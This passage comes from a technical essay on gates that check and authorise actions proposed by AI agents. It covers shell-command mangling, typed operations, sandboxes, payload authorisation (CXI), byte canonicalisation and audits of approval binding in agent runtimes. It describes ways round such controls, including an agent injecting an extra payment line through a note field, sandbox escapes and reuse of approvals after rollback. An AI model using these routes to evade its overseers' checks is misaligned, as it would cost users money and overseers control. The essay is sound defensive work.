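The 12 per cent therefore applies only to a selected group. No Bash call outside that group changed, so the 902 changed calls are about 2.8 per cent of all 32,259. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because the replay used the shortest wrapper each agent generates, and longer wrappers cut off more commands.

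For Bash, the wrapper merged pairs of backslashes and cut off very long commands. The cut commands failed with an error. But of the 663 calls with merged backslashes that ran before the researchers installed a repair, 535 performed the wrong action without reporting an error. A gate that inspected the agent's text would have approved and logged one command while the shell ran another.

Whether a command changes depends on how the agent's software starts the shell. On Linux, none of 161,214 Codex calls from outside the main data changed, because Codex passes the command to the shell as a single argument. But Terminus-2 types its commands into an interactive shell. In public runs of Terminus-2 and a related agent, 245 batches of keystrokes contained a tab or an exclamation mark that Bash might expand, and 186 of these batches changed.

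The resulting errors also mislead the agent. In the Windows data, 426 calls failed because Bash or Python could not parse them, but the agent's original text was valid in 306 of them. The agent received an error about its own command and often rewrote text that was already correct.

Adding more quotation marks is a poor repair because the next hop parses those too. It fixed only 3 of 30 faults that Yang and colleagues deliberately introduced. Their tool, INTACT, uses a route that the faulty hop does not parse. For Claude Code, it saves the command in a file and has the shell read the file. If no such route exists, it blocks the call. Repeating the same actions with the repair succeeded in 137 of 173 cases where a test task had failed after a changed call. INTACT also runs in a commercial product, but the counts of changed calls do not depend on how well INTACT works.

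INTACT delivers the agent's string faithfully, which makes an agent more reliable but does not make a malicious string safe. A gate can either avoid passing the proposer's string to a shell or limit what the shell can access. The table lists the options from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What the proposer controls | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated operation | The values in a typed request | Tasks that nobody foresaw |
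| A fixed program with an argument list | Some of the program's arguments | Pipes, wildcards and other shell features |
| A shell in a sandbox | Everything inside the sandbox | Approval of each effect inside it |

### Moving a file into the archive

Suppose a user selects `reports/october.txt` and tells an agent to "move this file into the archive folder". With a shell, the agent would probably write `mv reports/october.txt archive`. The effect depends on what `archive` is on the disk. If `archive` is a folder, the file goes into it and may overwrite one with the same name. If `archive` does not exist, the command moves the file to the top of the workspace and renames it `archive`. If `archive` is a symbolic link to a folder outside the workspace, the file goes there.

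A constructing gate could accept this request instead:

```json
{"type": "archive_file", "file": "reports/october.txt"}
```

The request has no destination field, because the gate's own settings identify the archive folder. The gate checks that the path is the one the user selected, then must confirm that both locations are actually inside the workspace. Comparing the text of the paths is not enough. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package* include a case in which Claude Code checked only whether a path began with the name of the working folder, so a neighbouring folder such as `project-old` would count as part of `project`. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/claude-code in npm* list another flaw, in which symbolic links bypassed a rule that denied access.

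On Linux, the gate can do the move as follows:

1. When it starts, it opens the workspace folder and keeps its descriptor.
2. It splits the requested path into the folder `reports` and the file name `october.txt`. It refuses a file name that is empty, is `.` or `..`, or contains a slash.
3. It opens `reports`, starting from the workspace descriptor, with settings that make the kernel refuse symbolic links and any path that leads out of the workspace.
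4. It opens `archive` in the same way.
5. It opens `october.txt` without following a link, checks that it is an ordinary file, and notes its identity number on the disk.
6. It asks the kernel to move the name `october.txt` from one open folder to the other, and to fail if the archive already has a file with that name.
7. It checks that the file now in the archive has the identity number it noted.

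In simplified code, leaving out steps 2, 5 and 7, the calls are:

```c
ws  = open("/work/project", O_PATH | O_DIRECTORY);
src = openat2(ws, "reports", RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS);
dst = openat2(ws, "archive", RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS);
renameat2(src, "october.txt", dst, "october.txt", RENAME_NOREPLACE);
```

Holding the folders open defeats the link attacks on Janus. If another process replaces `archive` with a link after step 4, the file still goes into the original folder. If a process moves the original folder, the file goes to the folder's new location, but a program confined to the workspace cannot move the folder out of it.

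One gap remains between steps 5 and 6. Linux moves a file by its name within a folder, so another process could swap in a different file just before the move. The gate would then archive the wrong file, detect the error in step 7, and have to move that file back. If that is unacceptable, the gate can pause the agent's processes during the move.

The kernel also rejects attempts to move a file this way between two disks. The gate would have to copy the file and delete the original, which can fail halfway, so it should either handle that case as a separate request type or refuse it.

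This is a lot of work for one small operation, and a typed operation can also make the agent less efficient. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared interfaces on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work. Agents with only typed tools used a median of 14 calls and 19,600 tokens of tool traffic per task. With Bash, they used less than half as many tokens, and a similar share of their calls succeeded. One likely reason is that one shell command can repeat an operation on many files, while typed tools need a call for each. A request type for archiving could accept a list of files, which would recover some of the savings.

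### A fixed program with an argument list

For some tasks it makes sense to use an existing program. On Linux, a gate can start one directly and give it a list of strings, without a shell. Each string arrives as written, so semicolons, dollar signs and asterisks have no special meaning to the operating system. A gate that offers a text search might always start `grep` with this list, in which only the last item comes from the request:

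```json
["/usr/bin/grep", "-F", "-e", "October rent"]
```

The program itself may still interpret its arguments. Here, `-e` marks the next item as the text to find, so `grep` doesn't treat it as an option if it begins with a hyphen, and `-F` makes `grep` search for it literally instead of as a pattern. Some programs have much more dangerous options. `find`, for example, can delete the files it finds or run another program on each. The gate's author therefore has to write the options and let the proposer fill in only values.

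A path in the list raises the same problem as any other name that the executor looks up. The gate can avoid this by opening the file itself, as in the archive example, and giving `grep` the open file as input. The gate should also set the program's working folder and environment variables, because otherwise the agent could change a variable that alters what the program does, even with a fixed list.

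Codex inspects commands as argument lists. According to OpenAI's documentation, it compares each list with patterns that the user has permitted. But if the program in the list is a shell, one of the arguments is again a string that can contain several commands. Codex splits such a string into separate commands only if it is a simple chain of plain words, with no variables or wildcards. The gate therefore doesn't have to predict most of the six steps above, but it still inspects a command that the agent wrote.

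Windows gives weaker protection because it passes a program one line of text, which the program splits into arguments itself. The 297 PowerShell calls in Yang and colleagues' study changed at this step. In 196 of them a value lost a quotation mark, and in 127 the program received a different number of arguments. A gate on Windows has to write the line by the rules of the program that will read it.

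### A shell in a sandbox

A programming agent has to compile code, run tests and install packages, often by combining programs in ways nobody can list beforehand. It can have a real shell if the operating system limits what the shell, and everything it starts, can reach. A sandbox with no network access blocks connections however an attacker writes the command. Rules on the tool call cannot do this because, as UT Austin's slides point out, they do not govern the processes the call starts.

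According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's default sandbox has no network access. Users who turn access on can permit or deny particular domains, and these rules also apply to scripts and to programs that a command starts.

Exceptions to sandboxing can remove part of its protection. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes letting common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval. One rule covers `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which read proposed code changes on GitHub. The sandbox no longer limits the damage such commands can do, so the rule has to be right about everything they can do.

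The user gives up control over individual effects inside the sandbox. An agent allowed to write to the workspace can delete everything in it, so the user needs a copy elsewhere.

### Code whose effects nobody can list

Suppose the agent writes a 200-line script to total October's invoices, update a spreadsheet and email the result. No general method can list everything an arbitrary program will do, for the same reason that none can determine whether it stops. Asking the user to read and approve the script helps little, since most people cannot predict its effects either.

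A better place for the gate is the edge of the sandbox. The script may do anything inside, and each attempt to affect the outside becomes a request:

- **Network calls.** The sandbox has no direct connection. To send the email, the script submits a request with a recipient and a body, and the gate writes and sends the message.
- **File writes.** The script works on a private copy of the folder. When it finishes, the gate compares the copy with the original and treats each changed file as a request to replace that file.
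- **Credentials.** The key to the mail account stays outside. The gate uses it for permitted messages, and the script never receives it.

For the invoice script, the user has to review one changed spreadsheet and one email instead of 200 lines of code. The review is the same whatever language the agent used, and whether or not the script started other programs.

This arrangement does not check whether the total in the email is correct, and it cannot stop a script from hiding a secret in a message the gate permits. A rule that checks only the destination's domain is especially weak here, since an attacker may have an account on the same service. The sandbox is also part of the trusted computing base, because a flaw in it could let the script bypass the gate.

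Requests that look harmless separately can also cause harm together. For example, an agent might copy a confidential file into a shared folder and later make that folder public. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a program released in 2026 that checks each tool call against a policy, did not detect such sequences as of April 2026.

Files are a risk if something outside the sandbox reads them later. Claude Code's 2026 advisories include a sandbox escape through its settings file. A build script or an instruction file for another agent could have a similar effect, so the gate should treat changes to these files as more dangerous than changes to a spreadsheet.

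### Payloads that another system interprets

Some requests at the boundary carry material that the receiving system will interpret, such as a database query or a change to source code. A typed request can name the repository, but the change itself is still free text. If the agent is fixing a bug reported by a stranger, that text has to depend on the stranger's words, so a rule against untrusted influence would block the task.

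*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes authorising the effect of such a payload instead of its text. In the design, called CXI, each receiving system has an *adapter* that works out what the payload would do in the system's current state. Trusted code, called the *validator*, decides whether that effect is acceptable.

| Payload | What the gate authorises |
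|---|---|
| Code change | The exact old and new content of each file, the version it applies to, and the permitted paths |
| Database query | The parsed query, its values, the database structure, the role it runs under, and what it may write |
| Shell command | An argument list, environment and working folder written by trusted code, plus the sandbox's limits |

CXI refuses to apply the same code change to a different version of the repository because the result may differ. It never runs raw shell text from an untrusted source.

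CXI also requires authority for each protected field and for the call itself. A file path from an error log may fill the path field after a check, but the word "approved" in the same log cannot fill the approval field. The permission to make the call works only once, which stops untrusted text from causing extra retries. All three authorisations must refer to the same *action manifest*, *m*, a complete record of the proposed action:

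```text
Admit(m) ⇒ Fields(m) ∧ Effects(m) ∧ Invoke(m)
```

Santos-Grueiro implemented the adapter for code changes and ran 400 tasks in which an agent worked on a repository. The agent completed 231 safely, and no unauthorised field, effect or call got through. Of the others, 73 failed because the model's output could not be parsed, 61 never received authority for their effect, and 35 ran as authorised but did not solve the task. In a smaller scripted test with six unsafe and six harmless actions, checking only the schema let all the unsafe actions through, while CXI blocked them and allowed the harmless ones.

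CXI depends heavily on its policies and validators. In an audit of the policies for 24 tools and other endpoints, Santos-Grueiro initially found 18 problems, half of them severe. Among other problems, policies had failed to mark some payloads as capable of causing effects. A company writing its own policies would probably make similar mistakes.

An authorised code change can still be bad. The adapter sets the content of every file and refuses some dangerous changes, such as code that runs automatically when someone installs a package. It does not check what an ordinary new function will do, so the changed program should first run in a sandbox without real credentials.

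## When the bytes must come from outside

Code changes are too varied for a gate to build from a few typed values, so CXI has to check text that the agent wrote. Bytes may also come from a trading service, which uses data the gate lacks to assemble a contract call that routes a trade through several markets. A company may have to forward a customer's document, whose contents the gate cannot compose. If the gate changes a single byte of a message that someone else has signed, the signature is no longer valid.

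A gate can usually do better than inspect such bytes and pass them on. Its designer can ask these questions in order and stop at the first "yes":

1. Does the executor need only a few values from the bytes? An invoice in PDF form supplies an amount and a reference, so the gate can treat those as an ordinary request and build the payment itself.
2. Can the bytes change and still serve their purpose? Then the gate reads them and writes new ones.
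3. Does the gate understand every field, and could it have written exactly the same bytes? Then it rebuilds them and compares.
4. Can the executor refuse any result outside limits that the gate sets? Then outsiders may choose how to reach the result.
5. Does the owner of everything else at risk sign the same bytes? Then the gate only has to protect what it contributes itself.

If every answer is "no", the gate can confine the program in a sandbox, use clear signing to help a person decide, or refuse. Many systems combine several of these methods.

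### Reading the bytes and writing new ones

To read and rebuild, the gate parses the input strictly, keeps only the fields it understands, writes new bytes from those fields and discards the original. This is how the gate ordinarily builds an effect, except that the request format is larger and less convenient.

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a *traffic normaliser* to counter the evasions that Ptacek and Newsham had found. This machine sits in the path of the traffic and removes ambiguities before the monitor or the target reads it.

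Suppose an attacker sends two versions of each letter in a four-letter word, as though the network had lost the first. In the order sent, the versions are `n` and `r`, then `o` and `i`, then `c` and `o`, then `t` and `e`. The target may read `root`, `nice` or any of 14 other strings, depending on which versions it keeps. A monitor could follow all 16 possibilities, but the number doubles with each further letter. The normaliser instead overwrites any later, conflicting version with the original, so both the monitor and the target read `noct`.

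Handley and colleagues looked for such ambiguities by going through the packet headers field by field, and identified more than 70 changes a normaliser could make. The table shows some of them.

| Part of the packet | Problem for the monitor | Change | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping fragments | Targets keep different copies | Reassemble the packet before forwarding it | Nothing, but it uses memory |
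| Limit on the number of routers | The packet may expire before the target | Raise a low limit | Tools that trace a packet's route |
| "Don't fragment" flag | A router inside the site may drop a large packet | Clear the flag | Discovery of the largest packet a route can carry |
| Optional instructions | Machines may treat them differently | Remove them | Some diagnostic tools |
| Padding | No known attack | Set it to zero | Nothing |

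They cleared the padding in case an attack they had overlooked depended on it. A gate that rewrites a field can remove attacks its designer never anticipated, which an inspecting gate cannot block.

Rewriting also makes the normaliser a target. It has to store fragments to reassemble them, so an attacker can fill its memory by sending fragments of packets it never completes. Handley and colleagues limit the memory for fragments and discard the oldest ones. Because the normaliser sits in the path, it can drop traffic it cannot process, but an attacker may exploit this to cut off legitimate users. Restarts are also a problem because the normaliser loses its record of open connections, and an attacker who keeps a connection open long enough can expect it to span a restart.

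Their normaliser handled 100,000 packets a second in a test that copied traffic within a computer's memory. It worked only on the network's own protocols, because no normaliser could track the state of every application behind it, so two web servers could still interpret the same normalised request differently.

Companies do something similar with documents, called *content disarm and reconstruction*. *Content Rebuild*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND catalogue of defensive techniques, defines it as rebuilding a file to its specification so that any unreferenced parts are removed. Glasswall's *File Security That Holds When the Network Doesn't*, a vendor's account, gives four steps: take the file apart, check each part against the format's published specification, discard whatever does not conform, and write a clean file from the rest. Unlike a virus scanner, the process does not need a list of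 known attacks. It does not handle executable programs, because removing their active content would make them useless.

A PDF or spreadsheet parser is a large program, and a hostile file may take control of it. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), another vendor's document, describes limiting the damage by having one component transform the complex file into a simple type of data and a separate engine verify the result. For example, the first component could turn each page into a grid of coloured dots. The verifier would then only have to check the grid's dimensions and the range of the colour values. An attacker who controlled the first component could still draw a false page, but could not get a macro past the verifier. The principles also call for treating embedded files this way, since a clean document may contain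 a hostile spreadsheet.

Every such conversion loses something. A grid of dots has no formulas, links or searchable text. Less drastic reconstruction keeps more, and Glasswall's *Content management* lists switches for scripts, forms, links, embedded files and metadata. It does not offer the "allow" setting for digital signatures, presumably because a signature covers the original bytes and would fail on any rebuilt file.

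If the signature matters, the gate can verify it before rebuilding, then sign its own statement naming the original signer. The recipient has to trust that the gate checked the signature correctly. The gate can also keep a copy of the original in storage that ordinary programs cannot open, in case someone needs it as evidence in a dispute.

### Accepting only what the gate would have written

Sometimes the recipient has to check the original signature, and a statement from the gate will not do. The gate can then parse the bytes, write its own version from the parsed object, and accept the original only if the two are identical. If `dec` is the parser, `enc` is the gate's writer and `b` is the original, the test is:

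```text
enc(dec(b)) = b
```

When the test succeeds, `b` is identical to the copy the gate would have written, so passing on either has the same effect. Justicz's CouchDB document would have failed the test, because the rewritten copy would have had only one `roles` field.

The test also ensures that the gate accepts only one spelling of each object. Brömme (2026), in *Canonicalization Failures as a Recurring Vulnerability Class*, calls this the uniqueness condition and distinguishes it from determinism. A program that always writes one half as `1/2` is deterministic, but if the program that reads its output also accepts `2/4`, the value still has two spellings, and an attacker may be able to use the second to get around a check. A gate that rebuilds the bytes and compares them refuses `2/4` because it doesn't match the rebuilt `1/2`.

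The test can inconvenience honest senders. CBOR Book's *Determinism* chapter explains that JSON, Protocol Buffers and the compact binary format CBOR all allow the same data to be encoded as different bytes, for example when two programs order the field names differently. The test would refuse much harmless JSON, so the sender and the gate should agree on a canonical form beforehand.

Some parsers make the comparison unnecessary. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic* (2025) describes EverParse, a tool for writing parsers with mathematical proofs. EverParse requires every format to be *non-malleable*, meaning that if two inputs parse to the same value, the parser must have consumed the same bytes from both. A gate with such a parser only has to check that no bytes are left over.

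Non-malleability is harder to achieve in formats that let later versions add fields. An older parser has to skip fields it does not recognise, so it reads two messages that differ only in such fields as the same. *VUPER* (2026), a verified parser for another binary format, therefore has a more qualified guarantee that allows for compatibility between versions.

Comparison is as safe as construction only if the gate can interpret everything in the parsed object. The writer reproduces the data in an Ethereum message exactly, whatever call it contains, so the message that Bybit's staff signed could have passed the test with its delegated call intact. The gate has to parse this inner data too, and refuse the message if it can't. The writer must also work from the parsed fields. If a library keeps the original text and returns that instead, the comparison always succeeds, even when the parser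 has misread the input.

The bytes must also have only one meaning for the executor. According to the documentation for BCS, the format of Sui blockchain transactions, each value has a single valid encoding, but only within one data type. The same eight bytes could be an amount in one type and a date in another, so the application has to enforce the type. Different meanings can also share an encoding within one type. In the Nomad incident, which Brömme cites, a stored value that stood for "empty" also counted as "confirmed". Comparing bytes would not reveal this, because the bytes are identical.

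Signed messages add a further complication, because the same message can have two valid signatures. ECDSA, a signature method used by Bitcoin and Ethereum, produces a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*). The pair (*r*, *n* − *s*), where *n* is a constant, is also valid for the same message and key, and anyone can calculate it without the private key. Both versions can pass the comparison, since each is a correctly written pair. A gate that detected repeats by a digest of the whole signed message would treat the second version as new and might act on the message twice. Ethereum rejects transactions with the larger *s*, but Brömme points out that the function contracts use to check signatures still accepts it. A gate can enforce Ethereum's rule itself and recognise repeats by a number inside the signed text.

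A constructing gate also copies the payee, account and currency from trusted records. A gate that compares bytes must check these values against the same records, because the proposer wrote them. If the bytes contain a name that the executor looks up later, such as a file path, the name's target can still change after the comparison.

### Fixing the result and leaving the route open

Suppose a user wants to exchange 1,000 USDC for ether at a market price of 2,500 USDC per ether, which should yield 0.4 ether. An outside service calculates the best route, which may pass through several markets, and supplies the contract call. The gate cannot evaluate the route, but it can specify that the wallet spends at most 1,000 USDC and receives at least 0.396 ether, 1 per cent less than the expected amount.

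If the user's wallet is a smart contract, it can enforce both limits while the exchange runs:

```text
before = ether in the wallet
move 1,000 USDC from the wallet to a helper contract
the helper makes the outside service's call
the helper sends everything it holds back to the wallet
require: ether in the wallet − before ≥ 0.396
```

If the last line fails, Ethereum undoes the whole transaction, including the move of the 1,000 USDC, and the user loses only the network fee. The outside service can use any markets in any order, and its call can even be malicious.

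The helper matters as much as the final check. If the wallet made the outside call itself, the call would have authority over everything the wallet owns. It could deliver 0.396 ether and also give an attacker an allowance over another token. The check would pass, and the attacker could take the other token later. The helper holds only the 1,000 USDC and has no rights over the wallet, so a hostile call could misuse only that USDC.

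A dishonest service can still keep the difference between 0.4 and 0.396 ether, worth about 10 USDC, within these limits. A higher minimum reduces this loss but makes honest exchanges fail more often when the price moves. The minimum also has to come from the user or from a price source that the proposer cannot change, because an agent that chose it could set it to zero. An expiry time also helps, because a minimum that was fair when it was set may be a bad price hours later.

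The final check must measure only the proceeds of the exchange. If another contract already owes the wallet 0.396 ether, a hostile route might trigger that payment during the exchange, and the check would count it as proceeds. The wallet can prevent this by counting only the ether that the helper returns.

Simpler outcome limits are common. A Sui transaction states a maximum fee and, according to Shinami's *Increase user engagement and retention by sponsoring transactions*, fails if the cost is higher. IOTA's *Sponsor Transactions with a Whitelist and Per-User Gas Allowances* describes an account on another blockchain that pays other people's fees, up to an allowance for each person. A company could similarly give a travel agent program a payment card with a 200-euro limit. The card caps the loss but does not guarantee a hotel room, whereas the exchange has a limit on each side.

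The method works only where the executor can measure the result and undo or refuse a bad one. A mail server, for example, cannot check whether a message will embarrass its sender, and cannot recall the message after sending it.

### Why simulation is weaker than a limit

Many wallets run a transaction on a copy of the blockchain's current state before signing it, and show the user the predicted result. This *simulation* can decode a complicated call without a description of the contract. But it predicts the result from a state that may change before the real transaction runs.

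Simulation has the same gap between check and use as Janus. In the exchange above, a simulation might correctly predict 0.4 ether. But if the route includes a contract the attacker controls, the attacker can change a setting in it after the wallet signs, so that the real exchange returns 0.05 ether. A wallet that relied on simulation would lose most of the money. With the minimum in place, the network would cancel the exchange.

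*Validation*, from the documentation of Sui's developer Mysten Labs, describes an option that adds random delays before a simulation or an execution to make this kind of timing harder. It calls the delays "mitigation, not prevention". Simulating a transaction that has its own limits is still worthwhile, because it can avoid the fee if the transaction would fail.

### Co-signing finished bytes on Sui

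The strongest case for accepting finished bytes comes from Sui's *sponsored transactions*, in which a company pays the network fee so that its users need not own any of Sui's currency. Both the user and the sponsor sign the transaction. Mysten Labs' *Basic Usage* recommends this order:

1. The user's program asks for the sponsor's address.
2. It builds the complete transaction and names the sponsor as the payer of the fee.
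3. The user signs those exact bytes.
4. The sponsor checks the bytes, adds its own signature and submits them.

The guide gives three reasons for this order. The sponsor knows exactly what it is signing, no half-signed transaction is left waiting for the user, and the user does not have to wait for the sponsor to build anything. The sponsor never rebuilds the bytes, because that would invalidate the user's signature.

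The sponsor has less need than a wallet or a bank to build the transaction it signs, because it contributes only the fee. The user's signature authorises what happens to the user's property. The sponsor can therefore safely sign a transaction whose purpose it does not fully understand, provided that its own loss is limited. If it built the transaction itself, it would have to learn how every supported application works, and the user would then have to inspect bytes that the sponsor had written.

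The bytes also cannot change between the sponsor's check and their execution. According to Sui's *Sponsored Transactions*, both signatures cover the whole transaction, including the fee details. A malicious server that intercepts the transaction cannot substitute another payment.

The arrangement is safe only if the sponsor checks everything that could cost it money. Mysten Labs' *Best Practices* tells operators to treat every transaction as untrusted until their policy has validated the exact bytes. The table lists the main checks and the likely result of skipping each.

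| Check | Without it |
|---|---|
| The sender is not the sponsor | The sponsor's signature could authorise actions on its own property |
| No command uses the sponsor's fee coin | A caller could spend that coin |
| Withdrawals come only from the sender | A caller could drain the sponsor's balance |
| The user's signature is valid for these bytes | The sponsor could sign something the user never approved |
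| The fee is below a set maximum | One transaction could cost as much as the network allows |
| The commands and functions match a template | The sponsor would pay for unrelated activity |
| Money moves as expected | A user could skip a payment that the sponsorship depends on |

Limiting the fee and listing the permitted functions do not remove all of the sponsor's risk. Sui charges for storing data and can refund part of the charge later. A user could try to have the sponsor pay for storage and send the refund elsewhere, so Mysten Labs recommends also checking the number and kind of commands and where value ends up.

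The withdrawal check shows how easily a policy can miss something. Mysten Labs' *Sponsor* explains that a check on the commands cannot detect a withdrawal from the sponsor's balance, because the withdrawal appears among the transaction's inputs. The software includes a separate check for withdrawals by default, but an operator's custom list replaces the default checks unless the operator includes them in it. An operator who added only a fee limit would lose the protection against withdrawals. The defaults include no fee limit, and Mysten Labs still labels the package experimental.

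If a check cannot run, for example because a server is unreachable, the sponsor does not sign. The default checks include a simulation, but a transaction that passes it may still fail later and cost the sponsor the fee. Sui's guide therefore also recommends limiting how often each user may request a signature. Its example limits are ten transactions a minute and a maximum fee of 50 million MIST, or 0.05 SUI, which together would cap the fees from one address at 0.5 SUI a minute. Someone with many addresses could multiply that, so the sponsor also needs to authenticate its users and keep only a small balance in the account that pays.

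None of these checks protects the user from a bad transaction. If an attacker controls the program that builds the bytes, the user may sign away a valuable object, and the sponsor will pay the fee. The user's wallet is a separate gate, and it should build the transaction itself where it can, because the user has much more to lose than the sponsor.

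## Testing whether a gate does what it claims

An operator who gives Sui's sponsorship software a custom list of checks can lose the protection against withdrawals without noticing. Any gate can differ from its documentation in this way, so a reviewer should begin with the running system. The reviewer can start by following one important value, such as the account that receives a payment, from the proposer to the executor and marking every place where a program parses the value, looks something up with it, fills in a default or stores it.

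### Tracing one value

Suppose a small company's agent pays suppliers through a gate whose documentation claims that it builds every payment itself. The agent sends this request:

```json
{"supplier": "sup-31", "amount_cents": 124000, "note": "Invoice 5512"}
```

The gate checks that the supplier exists and that the amount is at most 2,000 euros. It then puts the request in a queue and asks a manager to approve it. Once the manager approves it, a separate program called the worker writes a payment file and sends it to the bank. The table traces the receiving account.

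| Where | What happens | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Reads `sup-31` from the request | Parsed |
| Gate | Finds the supplier's name for the manager's screen | Resolved |
| Queue | Holds the agent's original text | Stored |
| Worker | Reads `sup-31` from the stored text | Parsed again |
| Worker | Finds the supplier's account number | Resolved again |
| Bank | Reads the account number from the payment file | Parsed |

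Two programs parse the agent's text and may get different results. The account number enters the payment only after the manager has approved the payment, so someone could change the number in between.

The note takes a worse route. The worker copies it to the end of a line in the payment file, and the bank treats each line as one payment. An agent can put a line break in the note, followed by a line of its own:

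```text
PAY;30554121;1240.00;;Invoice 5512
PAY;99887766;1900.00;;Invoice 5513
```

The agent wrote the entire second payment. If the executor interprets any of the proposer's bytes as instructions, the gate is an inspecting gate for those bytes, regardless of how it is documented. This gate did not even inspect them. The empty field between the semicolons is the currency, which the bank fills in, so the reviewer should mark a default there.

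Libraries often parse or copy data in places a reviewer doesn't see. To find those places, the reviewer can put a rare string such as `zq81x` in a field and search for it in the queue, the logs and the network traffic.

### Giving every parser the same input

Once the trace has identified the parsers, the reviewer can give them all the same inputs and look for differences. With this method, called *differential testing*, nobody has to work out the correct answer for each input.

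Its best-known use in security is testing how software checks certificates, the files websites use to prove their identity. For *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations*, Brubaker, Jana and colleagues collected 243,246 real certificates from the internet. They broke these into parts and combined the parts with some artificial ones to make 8,127,600 test certificates called *frankencerts*. Frankencerts parse as certificates, which random bytes almost never would, and they can break the rules in ways that no real certificate does.

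Brubaker and colleagues then tested the frankencerts on eight libraries that should all follow the same rules. They found 208 discrepancies, which they traced to 15 underlying causes. For example, MatrixSSL let anyone with a valid certificate of an old type issue fake certificates for any website. GnuTLS was meant to trust certificates of that type as authorities only if they were installed locally, but a mismatch between two settings made it trust others too. None of the real certificates triggered the GnuTLS flaw, so tests with ordinary certificates would have missed it.

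A reviewer should compare the warnings a gate gives as well as its decisions. When a certificate was both expired and self-signed, the NSS library reported only that it had expired. Safari and the Linux version of Chrome gave users the same incomplete warning. Many people ignore expiry warnings, and in this case they might have connected to an impostor.

Web servers have a similar problem. A website often has a front server that filters requests and passes them to a back server. If the two servers parse the end of a request differently, an attacker can hide a second request inside the first, an attack called *request smuggling*. *T-Reqs* (Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for finding these differences. The tool generates requests from a grammar, alters them and sends them to the servers under test, according to Kali Linux Tutorials' *T-Reqs-HTTP-Fuzzer*. PortSwigger's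 *A new tool discovers novel HTTP request smuggling techniques* reports that the tool has uncovered many new vulnerabilities.

In *The Silent Danger in HTTP*, Mu, Chen and colleagues argue that testing a server by its outputs alone is inefficient. Their tool, HDHunter, guides its search by tracking which code each input reaches, and they tried it on 19 HTTP implementations. It also tests how programs read responses. Gates need this testing too, because a gate that misreads a bank's reply might send a payment twice.

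To test a gate, a reviewer can recombine real requests and add repeated names, very large numbers and unusual spellings. The test must compare the values each parser extracts, not just whether each accepts the input, because both of CouchDB's parsers accepted the document that exploited the difference between them. Brubaker and colleagues regard a discrepancy as benign if the standard leaves the point open, but such a discrepancy between a gate and its executor can be as dangerous as any other.

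Some disagreements cause needless refusals but don't let an attacker do anything. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's format instead of the one RFC 8785 requires. For three of five sample numbers, a checker written in another language would compute a different digest and reject a valid approval.

### Changing or repeating an approved effect

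A reviewer can test whether an approval covers one exact effect by approving a harmless request, changing the stored arguments and seeing what runs. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues, who built Agent Step-Up, reported an audit of ten agent runtimes, the software that runs an agent and pauses it for approval. They ran nine with a stand-in for the language model, so the results do not depend on any model's behaviour. They only read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw, because running it requires a real model.

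They graded each runtime's binding by how much access an attacker would need:

- **Fail:** anyone who can call the documented function for resuming a paused agent can change what runs.
- **Partial:** the runtime resists that, but someone who can write to its database can change what runs.
- **Pass:** the runtime resists both.

An approver who edits the arguments is using the feature as intended, so this did not count against a runtime.

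They also tried to use each approval twice by repeating the same call, trying the approval on a different call, and resuming the agent again from an earlier saved state. The table shows the eight approval mechanisms whose binding they could measure.

| Mechanism | Binding | After a rollback | Handling of arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Runs twice | Refuses to resume if they differ |
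| AutoGen, code approval | Pass | Asks again | Runs exactly the approved code |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | Not applicable | Keeps them on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | Runs twice | Refused five mismatched confirmations, but trusts its session database |
| LangGraph | Fail | Runs twice | Runs whatever the saved state contains |
| Agno | Fail | Runs twice | Runs whatever the saved state contains |
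| Pydantic AI | Fail | Runs twice | Takes them from a message history that the caller supplies |
| CrewAI, check before tool calls | Fail, low severity | Asks again | A later step can change them |

Three mechanisms passed, one passed partially and four failed. In five of the eight, an approval could be used twice after a rollback because it had no unique number or expiry date of its own. Restoring a backup after a crash might allow the same reuse without any attacker.

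A gate that passes the binding test can still fail other tests. The MCP kit kept its arguments safe, but its prompt feature displayed identical requests for payments of 10 and 10,000.

Kodathala and colleagues wrote test procedures for the widely used products Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor, which they describe as proprietary, but did not run them. They also excluded 32 results from their counts because these came from reading code or documentation. The failures in the audit concern the approval feature each runtime documents, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps, for example by letting only a trusted service resume a paused agent.

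Results like these go out of date quickly. Arun Kumar reported the binding flaw in Agno for versions up to 3.0.9, but Kodathala and colleagues reproduced it in 3.0.10 and in 3.1.3, the latest release they tested. That release fixed simple reuse of an approval but not reuse after a rollback. A reviewer should therefore repeat the tests after every update, and should not assume a version is safe just because a published warning does not list it.

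### Comparing the screen, the log and the executor

A *property test* generates many inputs and checks that a rule holds for each. For an approval screen, the rule is that two different effects never look the same. The test creates pairs of effects that differ in one value, such as the text "true" and the logical value true, and compares their screens. The comparison should exclude any digest or request number, because these differ even when everything a person would read is identical.

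The sample approval card for Google's AP2 would fail this test. It shows the payee's name, which the merchant chooses, but the signed mandate uses a separate identifier for the payee. Two different payees can therefore look the same on the card. A property test can find such faults, but it cannot show whether a person would notice a difference that does appear on the screen.

To check the log, the reviewer can replace the executor with a program that only records what it receives. The recording should match both the log and the effect the person approved. In their experiments, Kodathala and colleagues likewise counted an attack as successful only if it appeared in the simulated service's own records, and ignored what the agent reported.

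### What a proof covers

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, while tests can only try some of them, but the proof applies only to the part of the system it describes. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) built a gate whose core is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs about programs. Python code passes each of the agent's calls to this core and runs the tool only if the core allows the call.

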